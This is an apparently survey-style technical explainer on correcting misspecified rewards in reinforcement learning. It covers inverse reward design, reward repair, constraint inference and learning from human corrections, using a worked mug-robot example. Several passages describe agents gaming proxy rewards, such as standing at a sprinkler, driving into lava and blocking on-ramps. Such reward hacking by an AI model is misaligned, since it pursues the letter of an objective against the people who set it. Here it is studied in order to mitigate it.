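Suppose the designer of the mug robot wrote (-1, 0, 0) for an empty table, with no laptop and no vase. There, the short path has features (1, 0, 0) and the long one has features (2, 0, 0). All four candidate rewards score them -1 and -2, so the robot takes the short path under any of them. Even a designer who cared about the laptop would have had no reason to prefer one weighting to another. The zeros in the proxy are therefore no evidence about whether the designer minds a mug near a laptop, and the agent's beliefs don't change. If each candidate starts at 0.25, it stays there.

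The same three numbers are much stronger evidence of the intended reward if the designer wrote them for scene 1, where both objects stand on the direct route. Suppose β is 1, the designer could have written any of the four weightings, and the robot always takes the best path under the weights it has. If the intended reward is "laptop", the path-length weights send the robot along path A, worth -4, while any other choice sends it along path B, worth -2. A designer with that intention would write the path-length weights about 4% of the time, compared with 48% for a designer who wanted only short paths. The posterior for the proxy rises to 0.79, and each rival falls to 0.07.

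One imagined demonstration of path A gives a similar answer, with 0.67 for the proxy. This differs from the exact figure because the approximation counts path B only once, even though a designer who wanted path B could have chosen any of three of the four possible proxies.

### Lavaland and the cautious planner

A posterior over rewards doesn't determine what the agent should do. Planning for the average reward, which Ramachandran and Amir proved minimises the expected loss, treats an unknown weight that averages zero the same as a weight known to be zero. If lava is equally likely to be very good or very bad, its average weight is zero and the robot drives through it. The mug robot has a similar problem in scene 1. If it gives the proxy a probability above two thirds, the average reward favours path A, even though A scores two points below B under each rival reward.

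Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a risk-averse planner. It draws a set of weightings from the posterior, finds each trajectory's worst score under those weightings, and chooses the trajectory whose worst score is highest. In scene 1 the worst score is -4 for path A and -2 for path B, so the robot goes round on path B. In scene 2 it takes path E, which avoids both objects.

Awkwardly, this rule's choice depends on where we set zero, even when the room and the user stay the same. If we measure every path in scene 1 relative to path A, path B scores -1 under the proxy and +2 under the rivals. Its worst score is -1, so the robot prefers path A, which scores 0. If we measure relative to path B instead, path A scores +1 under the proxy and -2 under the rivals, so the robot prefers path B.

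The planner therefore needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. Giving the starting state a reward of zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Giving the average features from the design environment a reward of zero makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The third version compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same weights. The second version did best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps, so it may not be the best choice elsewhere.

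They also compared choosing the worst weighting once for a whole trajectory with choosing it again at every step. Choosing at every step is more pessimistic, since no single reward need be that bad everywhere, but it was substantially more robust. They attribute this to the small sample of weightings, which may contain one that penalises lava and another that penalises some other terrain, but none that penalises both.

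The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid of cells based on the lava example. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recorded how often the robot entered lava, and compared IRD with a robot that simply optimised the proxy. They tested four variants:

| Variant | What the robot can observe | Why the proxy can fail |
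|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Lava never appeared in training, so its weight is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target |
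| Classifier features | A classifier's guess of grass, dirt or target | The classifier has no category for lava |

In the variants without terrain indicators, the designer's proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass. IRD substantially outperformed a robot that optimised the proxy literally. It reliably avoided the lava with terrain indicators, and did much the same on raw observations. The result on raw observations is more interesting because nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. Many linear rewards fitted the training behaviour equally well, some of them implicitly penalised the unfamiliar readings, and the planner took those penalties into account.

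Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had often labelled at least one lava cell as a target before the reward was applied. The inference also had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on these labels and estimate how much uncertainty to assign to that reward.

These results come from a toy world in which a program generated both the maps and the proxies. They show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious planner would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops. That paper also relaxes the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum of the given features, as long as the agent can do Bayesian inference over the alternatives.

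### A separate reward for each room

Designers usually want one reward that works in many environments. They adjust a weight to fix the robot's behaviour in one room, find that they have broken it in another, and go back and forth. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead. Their method, independent reward design, treats each proxy as an IRD observation and multiplies the probabilities together:

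P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Mᵢ is the environment for which the designer wrote proxy w̃ᵢ. The multiplication assumes that, given the intended reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment. A designer who copies the weights from the proxy for the previous environment and changes one would violate this assumption.

Suppose the mug robot's designer considers two rooms, one with only the laptop on the direct route and one with only the vase. They write the "laptop" weights for the first and the plain path-length weights for the second. The second room contains no laptop, so its proxy carries no information about the laptop weight, even though the two proxies give that weight different values. With β = 1 and the same four possible proxies, the posterior is 0.58 for "laptop", 0.21 for "both", 0.18 for path length alone and 0.03 for "vase". Averaging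 the two sets of weights would have halved the laptop penalty without any evidence that it should be smaller.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights in five grid worlds, either one world at a time (independent design) or all together (joint design). In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also produced 69.8% less regret, or lost reward, in new environments.

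Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the jointly designed reward. This improved the joint reward, but independent design still produced significantly less regret in both studies.

Three further experiments, with 80 participants each, examined when the method helps. Averaged over all of them, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two, the trade-offs were easy with or without the method, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Environments in which few rewards produced the right path took longer to design for, but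 led to less regret because they left less ambiguity.

The experimenters showed participants the desired trajectory and asked them to write a reward that reproduced it. This made regret measurable, but it meant that participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is one of the hard parts of designing a reward. The studies give good evidence that people can tune rewards for several small problems more easily than for one large one. They give weaker evidence about whether a designer's proxies would reveal a preference that the designer hadn't yet worked out.

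### Adding the user's demonstration

The agent can combine a proxy and demonstrations in one posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the written weights and the probability of each demonstrated choice. This again assumes that the same intended reward underlies all of the evidence. The table shows the mug robot's beliefs for each room the designer might have had in mind, after the user has chosen path B in scene 1 and path D in scene 2.

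| Candidate reward | Empty table: before demonstrations | Empty table: after B and D | Scene 1: before demonstrations | Scene 1: after B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Laptop | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Vase | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

If the designer had an empty table in mind, the proxy is consistent with the user's demonstrations, which settle the matter as before. If the designer had scene 1 in mind, they conflict, because the proxy implies that path A is good there and the user has just rejected it.

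The conflict looks worse if the agent trusts both people more. If β is 5 for each of them and the only evidence is the proxy written for scene 1 and the demonstration of path B, the agent ends up more than 99% sure that the proxy is the intended reward. Yet a user who cared only about short paths would choose B less than 1% of the time. The agent still favors the proxy because a designer with any of the rival rewards in mind would write it less than once in 60,000 times. Every candidate explains the evidence very poorly, but the posterior shows only how the candidates compare with each other. An agent should therefore also check the probabilities before rescaling, since very low values for every candidate suggest that something is wrong with the model.

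Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, study this problem for two conflicting rewards. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation. At least one method of inferring her preferences gives a confident but wrong answer, and the agent doesn't know which. They argue that the agent should therefore become less certain, whereas multiplying the probabilities from the two methods often makes it more certain.

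Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a set of trajectories, a random proportion of which come from optimising one reward and the rest from optimising the other. It then finds a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with new proportions builds up a distribution over rewards. In scene 1, with β at 1 and the length weight fixed at -1, if a quarter of the simulated trajectories follow path A and the rest follow path B, the fitted reward has a total object penalty of about 2.1. An even split gives a penalty of 1, which makes the two paths equally good.

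Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward from this distribution does at least as well, under the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. The guarantee applies to the environment in which the agent simulated the behaviour, and it assumes that the agent plans with the same degree of randomness as in the simulation. It is modest, but no method of this kind can offer a stronger guarantee without knowing which source to trust.

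Being cautious about both sources can conflict with learning from what they agree on. In a small cooking world, the agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. One reward puts a large positive weight on cake, the other puts a large positive weight on toast, and both put a small positive weight on pasta. Optimising either reward leads the agent to make dough, so an agent that trusts this agreement should make it. But if the weight on cake is wrong in one reward and the weight on toast is wrong in the other, the person may want pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. An agent using Multitask Inverse Reward Design makes the dough, while one using a variant that mixes the two rewards feature by feature keeps the flour.

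The better choice depends on how the sources are likely to be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a policy learned from demonstrations could replace one of the two rewards, which would suit combining a designer's proxy with a user's behaviour. They leave this to future work, along with tests in realistic environments.

### When the proxy fails where it was designed

IRD relies entirely on the behaviour the proxy produces in the design environment, so it must assume that behaviour is roughly right. This assumption is plausible when a designer watches the robot and adjusts the weights until it does what they want. But reward hacking can also happen in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their benchmarks violate the assumption, and they learn a correction to the proxy that doesn't depend on that assumption.

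The failure misleads the agent as well as losing information. Given the mean-velocity proxy from the driving example and the same roads, an IRD agent would treat cars blocking the on-ramps as β demonstrations of good driving. A higher β, meant to express trust in a competent designer, would make the agent more confident in this wrong conclusion. The scene 1 columns of the table show the same effect on a small scale. When a designer carelessly writes the path-length proxy with the laptop in plain view, the agent ends up more than 50% confident that the laptop doesn't matter.

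Agents can find such exploits without help. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an agent that trained only on a proxy reward and found two ways to game it. The experimenters had built a gap between the proxy and the true reward into this small world, so the result shows that the problem can occur but provides little evidence of how often it does. Their remedy adds a constraint on a separate cost signal and guarantees a minimum true reward if the agent strictly obeys the constraint, but someone has to know what the cost should measure.

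A careful designer can also approve a bad proxy by checking it too early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training, but that this relationship breaks down once optimisation pushes the model towards unfamiliar outputs. The IRD formula could in principle allow for this, because φ̃ depends on a model of the agent. If the designer watched a half-trained robot, the relevant evidence is the features of that robot's behaviour, so somebody would have to record what the designer saw.

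The harder problem is that IRD measures a designer's mistake by its consequences. It assigns a very low probability to a designer choosing a proxy that leads to disaster in the design environment, even if the proxy's weights are almost right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives reason to doubt that such choices are so unlikely. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the final goal, but then spends a very long time elsewhere before it can return. If the proxy also gives a small reward for a useful intermediate step, the agent does better by staying at that step forever. Rewarding a means along with an end is an easy mistake, and here it ruins the agent's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they use one simple model of designers' errors and leave systematic biases to later work.

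*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown, as IRD does, but assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. This fits a designer who writes down an approximation of their goals without tuning it to the environment where the agent will act. When interpreting the proxy, the agent therefore cannot assume that it leads to good behaviour in that environment, which has to be proved.

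Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumption with a weaker one. They suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations that some known reference policy visits. Their agent then plans for the worst reward with that correlation, which resembles the cautious planner in Lavaland but needs no posterior. They prove that a policy improves on the reference policy by at least

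r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

where G is the policy's gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. Both the gain and the improvement are in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.5 and G is 1. With χ² at 1.2, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.11. With χ² at 2, it becomes a possible loss of 0.37, so the same proxy gain is less trustworthy when the agent has to behave more strangely to get it. The guarantee disappears if the policy does things the reference policy never does, because nothing then limits how bad the true reward could be.

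In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and fine-tuning a language model, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that also stays close to a reference policy. This is partly expected because the method optimises worst-case return, but it also remained competitive on the true reward. A version restricted to known features was less cautious and easier to interpret, but performed worse when the true reward used features missing from its list. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose r, and the values they selected ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Like β in inverse reward design, r expresses how far to trust the proxy, which can't be determined from the proxy alone.

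## Can the existing reward be repaired instead of relearned?

A single number such as r describes trust in the proxy as a whole, but many proxies are sound in most places and badly wrong in a few. The mean-velocity proxy, for instance, goes wrong mainly at the on-ramps. Reward repair keeps the proxy and learns a correction to it:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The agent then trains on the sum.

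We can write any intended reward in this form by letting g be whatever the proxy lacks, so the form doesn't restrict what the intended reward can be. Repair saves effort only if g is simpler than a complete reward and the learning method exploits that, for example by leaving g at zero until the evidence requires a change. For the mug robot's user with the "laptop" weights, g is -3 times the closeness to the laptop, so the agent has to learn one weight instead of three.

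Keeping part of the proxy also removes some of the ambiguity in the user's behaviour. Choices in scene 2 alone cannot distinguish the "laptop" weights from (0, -2, 1), but a repair that holds the length weight at -1 rules out the second set. With a known β, enough choices in scene 2 would then determine both object penalties. But the fixed length weight comes from the designer, so if the user's weights are (0, -2, 1), the repaired reward will fit all the user's choices in scene 2 and still be wrong.

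### Lowering one path or raising the other

Suppose the user says that path B is better than path A in scene 1. The proxy scores A at -1 and B at -2, so it needs a correction. Setting g(A) to -2 lowers A to -3, while setting g(B) to +2 raises B to 0. Either way, B leads by one point and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the user's answer a probability of 0.73, so the agent cannot tell from the answer which correction to make.

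The two corrections have different effects on paths the user hasn't compared. If the agent builds its correction from the three features, lowering A leaves the length weight at -1 and adds object penalties totalling two points, while raising B moves the length weight from -1 to 0 and adds object penalties totalling one point. In an empty room, the robot still takes the short path if A was lowered, but is indifferent to path length if B was raised. Raising B by three points instead of two would make the robot prefer longer paths.

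The choice also affects what the agent tries next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an example that we can picture as an agent choosing one of many doors. A poor door has the highest proxy reward, and the best door has the second highest. The user compares the poor door with a decent one and prefers the decent one. If the agent lowers the poor door's reward, the best door now ranks first, so the agent tries it next. If the agent instead raises the decent door's reward above the poor one's, it tries the decent door and may never try the best.

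With n doors, lowering finds the best one after one well-chosen comparison. An agent that compared random pairs would need n/2 comparisons on average, even if it updated its reward the same way. The example favors the method because the proxy already ranked the best door second.

### How Preference-Based Reward Repair works

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build the bias towards lowering into a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It represents g as a neural network and fits it by minimising a loss with three terms:

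L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ_preferred)²]

Here g(τ) is the total correction to the reward along trajectory τ. L_pref is the usual preference loss, which falls as the repaired reward makes the user's answers more probable. The λ₁ term averages over pairs that the original proxy ranked the same way as the user, and discourages changes to the reward of either trajectory. The λ₂ term averages over the remaining pairs and discourages changes only to the reward of the preferred trajectory.

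In the mug example, the proxy disagrees with the user about A and B, so the λ₂ term applies. Lowering A by two points and raising B by two points both give a preference loss of 0.31, but raising B adds a penalty of 4λ₂ and lowering A adds none, so lowering A gives the smaller total loss. The loss therefore determines which path's reward to change, but not which feature of that path, the laptop or the vase, caused the disagreement.

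The penalties apply to a trajectory's total correction, so positive and negative corrections along the way can cancel. A potential-shaping term that is zero at the start, such as the doorway bonus from earlier, can therefore enter g without penalty.

The design suits proxies that are too optimistic, meaning they never underestimate the reward for a step, such as a proxy that merely omits penalties. Some other proxies do underestimate it, so the method weakens the bias as evidence accumulates. In the experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs on which the proxy and the user agree.

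The comparisons come from a repeated cycle. The agent trains a policy on the current repaired reward, then generates trajectories from that policy and a reference policy. The user compares trajectories across the two policies, and the agent refits g to all the answers so far. The reference policy might follow simple rules or imitate a few demonstrations. It provides contrast, so it doesn't have to perform well. Replacing it with a randomly initialised policy left performance largely unchanged.

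This cycle can stop too early. In another corridor example, the agent moves to a different door from the reference policy's, and the user confirms that it is better. The proxy already ranked that door higher, so g does not change, even though the agent has not tried an even better door.

### Reading a demonstration as a preference

Preference-Based Reward Repair learns from preferences, so the agent has to turn a demonstration into a comparison before using it. The natural way is to pair the user's path with the path the robot was about to take. For example, if the user stops the robot on path A and carries the mug along path B, the agent records "B is better than A".

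This loses no information in scene 1, where A and B are the only paths, but it loses a little in scene 2. If the robot set off along path C and the user demonstrated D, the comparison records that D beat C but omits that D also beat E. With β = 1, the posterior for "laptop" after both scenes is 0.58, compared with 0.62 when the agent treats D as a choice among three paths. The posterior for "both" rises from 0.24 to 0.30, because D and C score the same under that hypothesis and only the comparison with E was evidence against it.

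The conversion is riskier if the agent applies it to paths the user never saw. If the agent assumed the demonstration was better than every path it produced later, it would keep penalising its own behaviour even after that behaviour became better than the user's. In the cycle above, a person still judges each new pair and can say when the agent's path is better.

### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of one version of their method grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round. This guarantee matches that of an earlier method that learns a reward from scratch, up to a constant factor.

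The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features have known bounds, and that the user's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. It covers environments with known transition probabilities, and small ones in which the agent can estimate them. As a safeguard, the version in the proof also tracks every policy that might still be optimal. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would provide too little information, it compares a more informative pair.

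The experiments omit this safeguard because finding the more informative pair is intractable with neural-network rewards, so the square-root bound doesn't apply to them. A separate theorem shows that, without the safeguard but with unlimited data, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is very weak when the reference policy is random. The theorem also assumes that users answer without error and judge each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, whereas the simulated users in the experiments compared total rewards and sometimes erred.

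### The benchmark results

The experiments use four tasks in which training on the proxy is known to produce reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Rewards low financial cost instead of low health risk | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
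| Merging traffic | Rewards mean speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, Preference-Based Reward Repair performed much better than every alternative on three tasks. On the traffic task, it performed as well as a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all tasks, and it always outperformed its own reference policy. It also outperformed a method that trained on the unrepaired proxy while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. That method works well only when the reference policy is already good.

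Each result averages only three training runs. A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 17 hours to complete one round of the pandemic task. The experiments show that repair needs fewer comparisons than competing methods, but they don't show that the number is practical for an ordinary user.

Removing the λ terms made performance lower and less stable on all four tasks. Without them, the agent in the tomato world learned to overvalue the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered and stopped exploring the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a tomato proxy that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes, which violated the optimism assumption. Repair still succeeded but needed more comparisons.

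A repaired reward can still fail under further training. On the insulin task, training for longer on the final repaired reward eventually made performance worse, presumably because the agent began behaving in ways that no comparison had covered. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better results.

The residual reward model, which Chenyang Cao and co-workers proposed in 2025, uses the same sum of a proxy and a learned correction, and fits the correction with the ordinary preference loss. To choose which pairs of the agent's trajectories to have compared, it trains several copies of the correction and selects the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the method performed strongly on robotic manipulation tasks, but their own implementation of it did poorly in the tomato world.

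There the proxy sent the agent straight to the sprinkler, past three tomatoes. All the trajectories available for comparison came from this policy, and those that watered more of the three tomatoes were preferred. The correction therefore raised the reward around those tomatoes, which drew the agent back to the same corner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robotics proxies worked because they already led to meaningful progress on the real task. That explanation is plausible, though their implementation also used a different training algorithm from the original. Adding the λ terms to their implementation did not close the gap in most tasks, so the reference policy seems to matter as well.

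### Inferring what the user avoids

Another form of repair leaves the proxy's scores unchanged and adds prohibitions inferred directly from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal reward, such as "reach the goal by a short route", and look for the constraints that best explain why people depart from it. A constraint can forbid a place, an action or anything that produces a given feature.

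They apply the Boltzmann model to the trajectories that a set of constraints C still allows:

P(ξ | C) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Z(C)

R(ξ) is the nominal reward of trajectory ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · R(ξ)) over the trajectories allowed under C. A forbidden trajectory has probability zero. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, so the demonstrated trajectories become more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

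In scene 1, the path-length proxy gives path A a probability of 0.73 and path B 0.27. The constraint "never near the laptop" removes A and raises the probability of B to 1. "Never near the vase" has the same effect, as does forbidding both, so no number of demonstrations in scene 1 can distinguish the three constraints.

In Scene 2, the user's path D passes the vase, which rules out the vase prohibition. Forbidding closeness to the laptop removes path C and raises the probability of D from 0.42 to 0.73. The posterior over penalties, which allowed for mistakes, still gave "both" a probability of 0.24. This method doesn't allow for them, so if the user passed the laptop by mistake on one trip in a hundred, it would discard the laptop prohibition, however carefully they avoided the laptop on the other 99. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration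 respects it.

The search also needs limits, because a constraint that forbade everything except the demonstrations would fit them best, but the agent would learn nothing from it. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but they prove that this greedy search removes at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair when choosing two constraints, and at least about 63% as much as the best combination when choosing more.

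In a test on 100 simulated demonstrations in a nine-by-nine grid, the method recovered constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so that move would have been rare even if it were allowed, and its absence was little evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, the inferred constraints fitted the data closely but included many false ones.

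In a second test, Scobee and Sastry learned the nominal reward from people crossing an empty space, then had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. From these walks, the method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three false prohibitions elsewhere. The test is small, but it fits the repair problem well because the old reward was right until the obstacle was added.

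A prohibition does not capture how strong a dislike is. A user with the "laptop" weights would tolerate passing the laptop if the detour were more than three units longer. A robot that has learned "never near the laptop" would take any detour, however long, and would not deliver the mug if every route passed near the laptop.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses penalties instead. Each feature has a switch for whether it is a constraint and a weight for how heavily to penalize violations, and the agent computes a posterior over both. The agent adds these penalties to the known nominal reward, so the method is additive repair with a particularly simple g. The user sorts complete trajectories, good and bad, into ranked groups, so the agent never has to treat a bad one as something to imitate.

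Papadimitriou and Brown point out that a ranking doesn't show how much worse one trajectory is than another. If a user ranks each pair only once, the gap can't be estimated from how often they misrank it either. Their method therefore has users specify relative gaps, for example that the step from good to bad is about twice as large as the step from bad to very bad. In one test environment, the penalty was 10 points for entering one region and 100 for entering another. Learning from rankings alone tends to make these penalties too similar. They report more accurate penalties than earlier methods in simulation, where the trajectories came from trained policies rather than people. The method also needs less computation because it scores only the trajectories it already has instead of planning again for each candidate reward.

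### Corrected actions

A user who can't demonstrate a whole task may still recognise a bad move. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents ICoPro, a method that combines a proxy reward with corrections from such a user. The user watches a short segment of the agent's behaviour, picks a moment and names a better action. This requires a finite list of actions, so the method suits a video game controller more than a robot arm that someone pushes by hand.

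ICoPro learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state. In each round, it first adjusts the Q-function so that the user's chosen actions score higher than all others by a fixed margin. It then trains on the proxy reward while still enforcing the margin. During that training, in states without corrections, it also treats its own recent best actions as if the user had chosen them, which keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

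Jiang and colleagues expect the proxy and the user to make mistakes in different situations, so that each can compensate for the other. If both are wrong about the same situation, ICoPro has no third source of information to correct them.

The user corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, a simulated user scored 66 points. An agent trained on the proxy alone scored 2, one trained on corrections alone scored 25, and ICoPro scored 62. ICoPro's advantage varied between games. In Alien, ICoPro and an agent that copied all the corrections both scored about 2,360.

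These Atari results are limited evidence about misspecification because Jiang and colleagues trained the simulated users on the same rewards that served as the agent's proxy. The corrections therefore mostly helped the agent learn the proxy's task faster. The highway driving tests are more relevant because the user and the agent had different rewards. ICoPro quickly approached the user's driving style under several proxies, while training on the proxies alone gave unstable results.

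Jiang and colleagues also collected 500 corrections from people. In the highway driving task, with a proxy reward that only penalised crashes, ICoPro produced a driver that went fast and overtook other cars, but crashed in 22% of episodes. Copying the corrections alone produced a slower driver that crashed in 41% of episodes. In simulation, ICoPro still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

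ICoPro doesn't produce a repaired reward. Its Q-function mixes the proxy's predictions with the user's recommendations for the states the agent has trained in. If somebody moves the vase, the robot has no corrected reward to plan a new route with, so it would have to generalise from its old action scores or ask for more corrections. This matters more for a robot in someone's home than for a game with fixed rules.

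### Marked failures and explanations

Pointing at behaviour that went wrong may be easier still. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), a user periodically inspects the agent's best trajectories during training, marks the bad parts and explains the problem. The method, ITERS, then learns to predict how often the user would mark a stretch of behaviour and turns that prediction into a penalty. A parameter λ sets the penalty's strength relative to the proxy reward.

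An explanation can name a feature or an action, or state a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS creates 10,000 variations on each marked example, keeping the parts that the user named and randomising the others. If the user marked path A and blamed the laptop, the variations would all pass close to the laptop, but their distance from the vase would vary. The penalty would then apply to passing close to the laptop, whereas the marked path alone would leave it unclear whether the laptop or the vase was the problem.

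Gajcin and colleagues tested this on three faulty rewards. In a small grid world, the agent lost a point for every step forward but none for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached the goal. In a highway task, the faulty reward didn't penalise changing lanes, and in a stock-management task it left out delivery costs. With the best value of λ, ITERS eventually matched an agent trained on the true reward. The highway comparison was based on how often the agent changed lanes.

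The simulated user marked an average of 3 trajectories in the grid world, 4.34 in stock management and 123.33 on the highway. Gajcin and colleagues attribute the higher highway number to the many ways a car can change lanes too often. These numbers are far smaller than those for Preference-Based Reward Repair, but the tasks are easier and each explanation conveys more than a comparison. The simulated user also recognised the fault perfectly and gave exactly the right reason for it. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the method with people or compare it with another repair method.

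The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered and was hard to guess. In the grid world, λ = 0.1 worked best and 0.2 was slower, possibly because large penalties also discouraged good behaviour. On the highway, λ had to be 2, and 1 was not enough within 50 rounds. Gajcin and colleagues tuned λ by hand, using the true reward to judge progress, but someone correcting a real proxy would have to judge by watching the agent.

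ITERS repairs a reward only by lowering it. This suits a reward that fails to penalise something bad, but the user has no direct way to say that the agent undervalues something good. The penalty can depend on several recent steps, so ITERS can penalise the third lane change in quick succession without penalising lane changes in general. A correction based on a single step cannot do this unless the state includes a count of recent lane changes.

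### When to start afresh

Repairing the proxy helps little when it is wrong almost everywhere. The correction then has to cancel the old reward and supply a new one, which may be harder than learning the new one directly. For a user with the weights (0, -2, 1), the mug robot's correction is (1, -2, 1). This changes all three weights, so starting from the proxy saves no work. A method that only adds penalties or prohibitions could not learn that this user doesn't mind a longer walk.

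Repair is most likely to fail when the proxy reward was designed around somebody else's wishes. If the designer only forgot a penalty, the reward is still useful for the rest of the task, but it may be a poor starting point for a new user with different priorities. A simple check is to collect some comparisons from the new user and measure how often the proxy agrees with them. If it does no better than chance on a varied sample, there is little reason to keep it.

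Learning a new reward from scratch also makes sense when feedback is easy to collect and the proxy steers the agent away from informative behaviour, as in the tomato world. This is a weaker reason, because a good reference policy can solve that problem too. A new reward also brings its own errors. In the tomato task's comparisons, trajectories that visited more tomatoes always won. After 1,800 comparisons, the agent that learned from scratch had a reward that treated being on a tomato square as good in itself, so it stayed on one.

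## What does a correction made in mid-task say?

Most of these repair methods collect feedback, then retrain the agent. But a user standing next to a robot arm that is about to carry a mug over a laptop will probably just push the arm away. The robot then has a few seconds to work out what was wrong with its plan.

Most robots treat such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm yields like a spring while someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the intended reward.

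### From a push to new weights

The robot first bends its planned path to fit the push, as in Jeon and colleagues' account of corrections:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

ξ_R is the planned path and ξ_H is the bent one, which the robot treats as the path the user wanted. U lists the force at each moment, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The matrix A keeps the bend smooth by linking each point on the path to its neighbours, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

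The robot then compares the features Φ of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference times a step size α:

w_new = w_old + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Finally, it plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task. Because the robot has changed its reward and not just its path, one push can affect its behaviour later in the task. If someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it will also keep further from the next.

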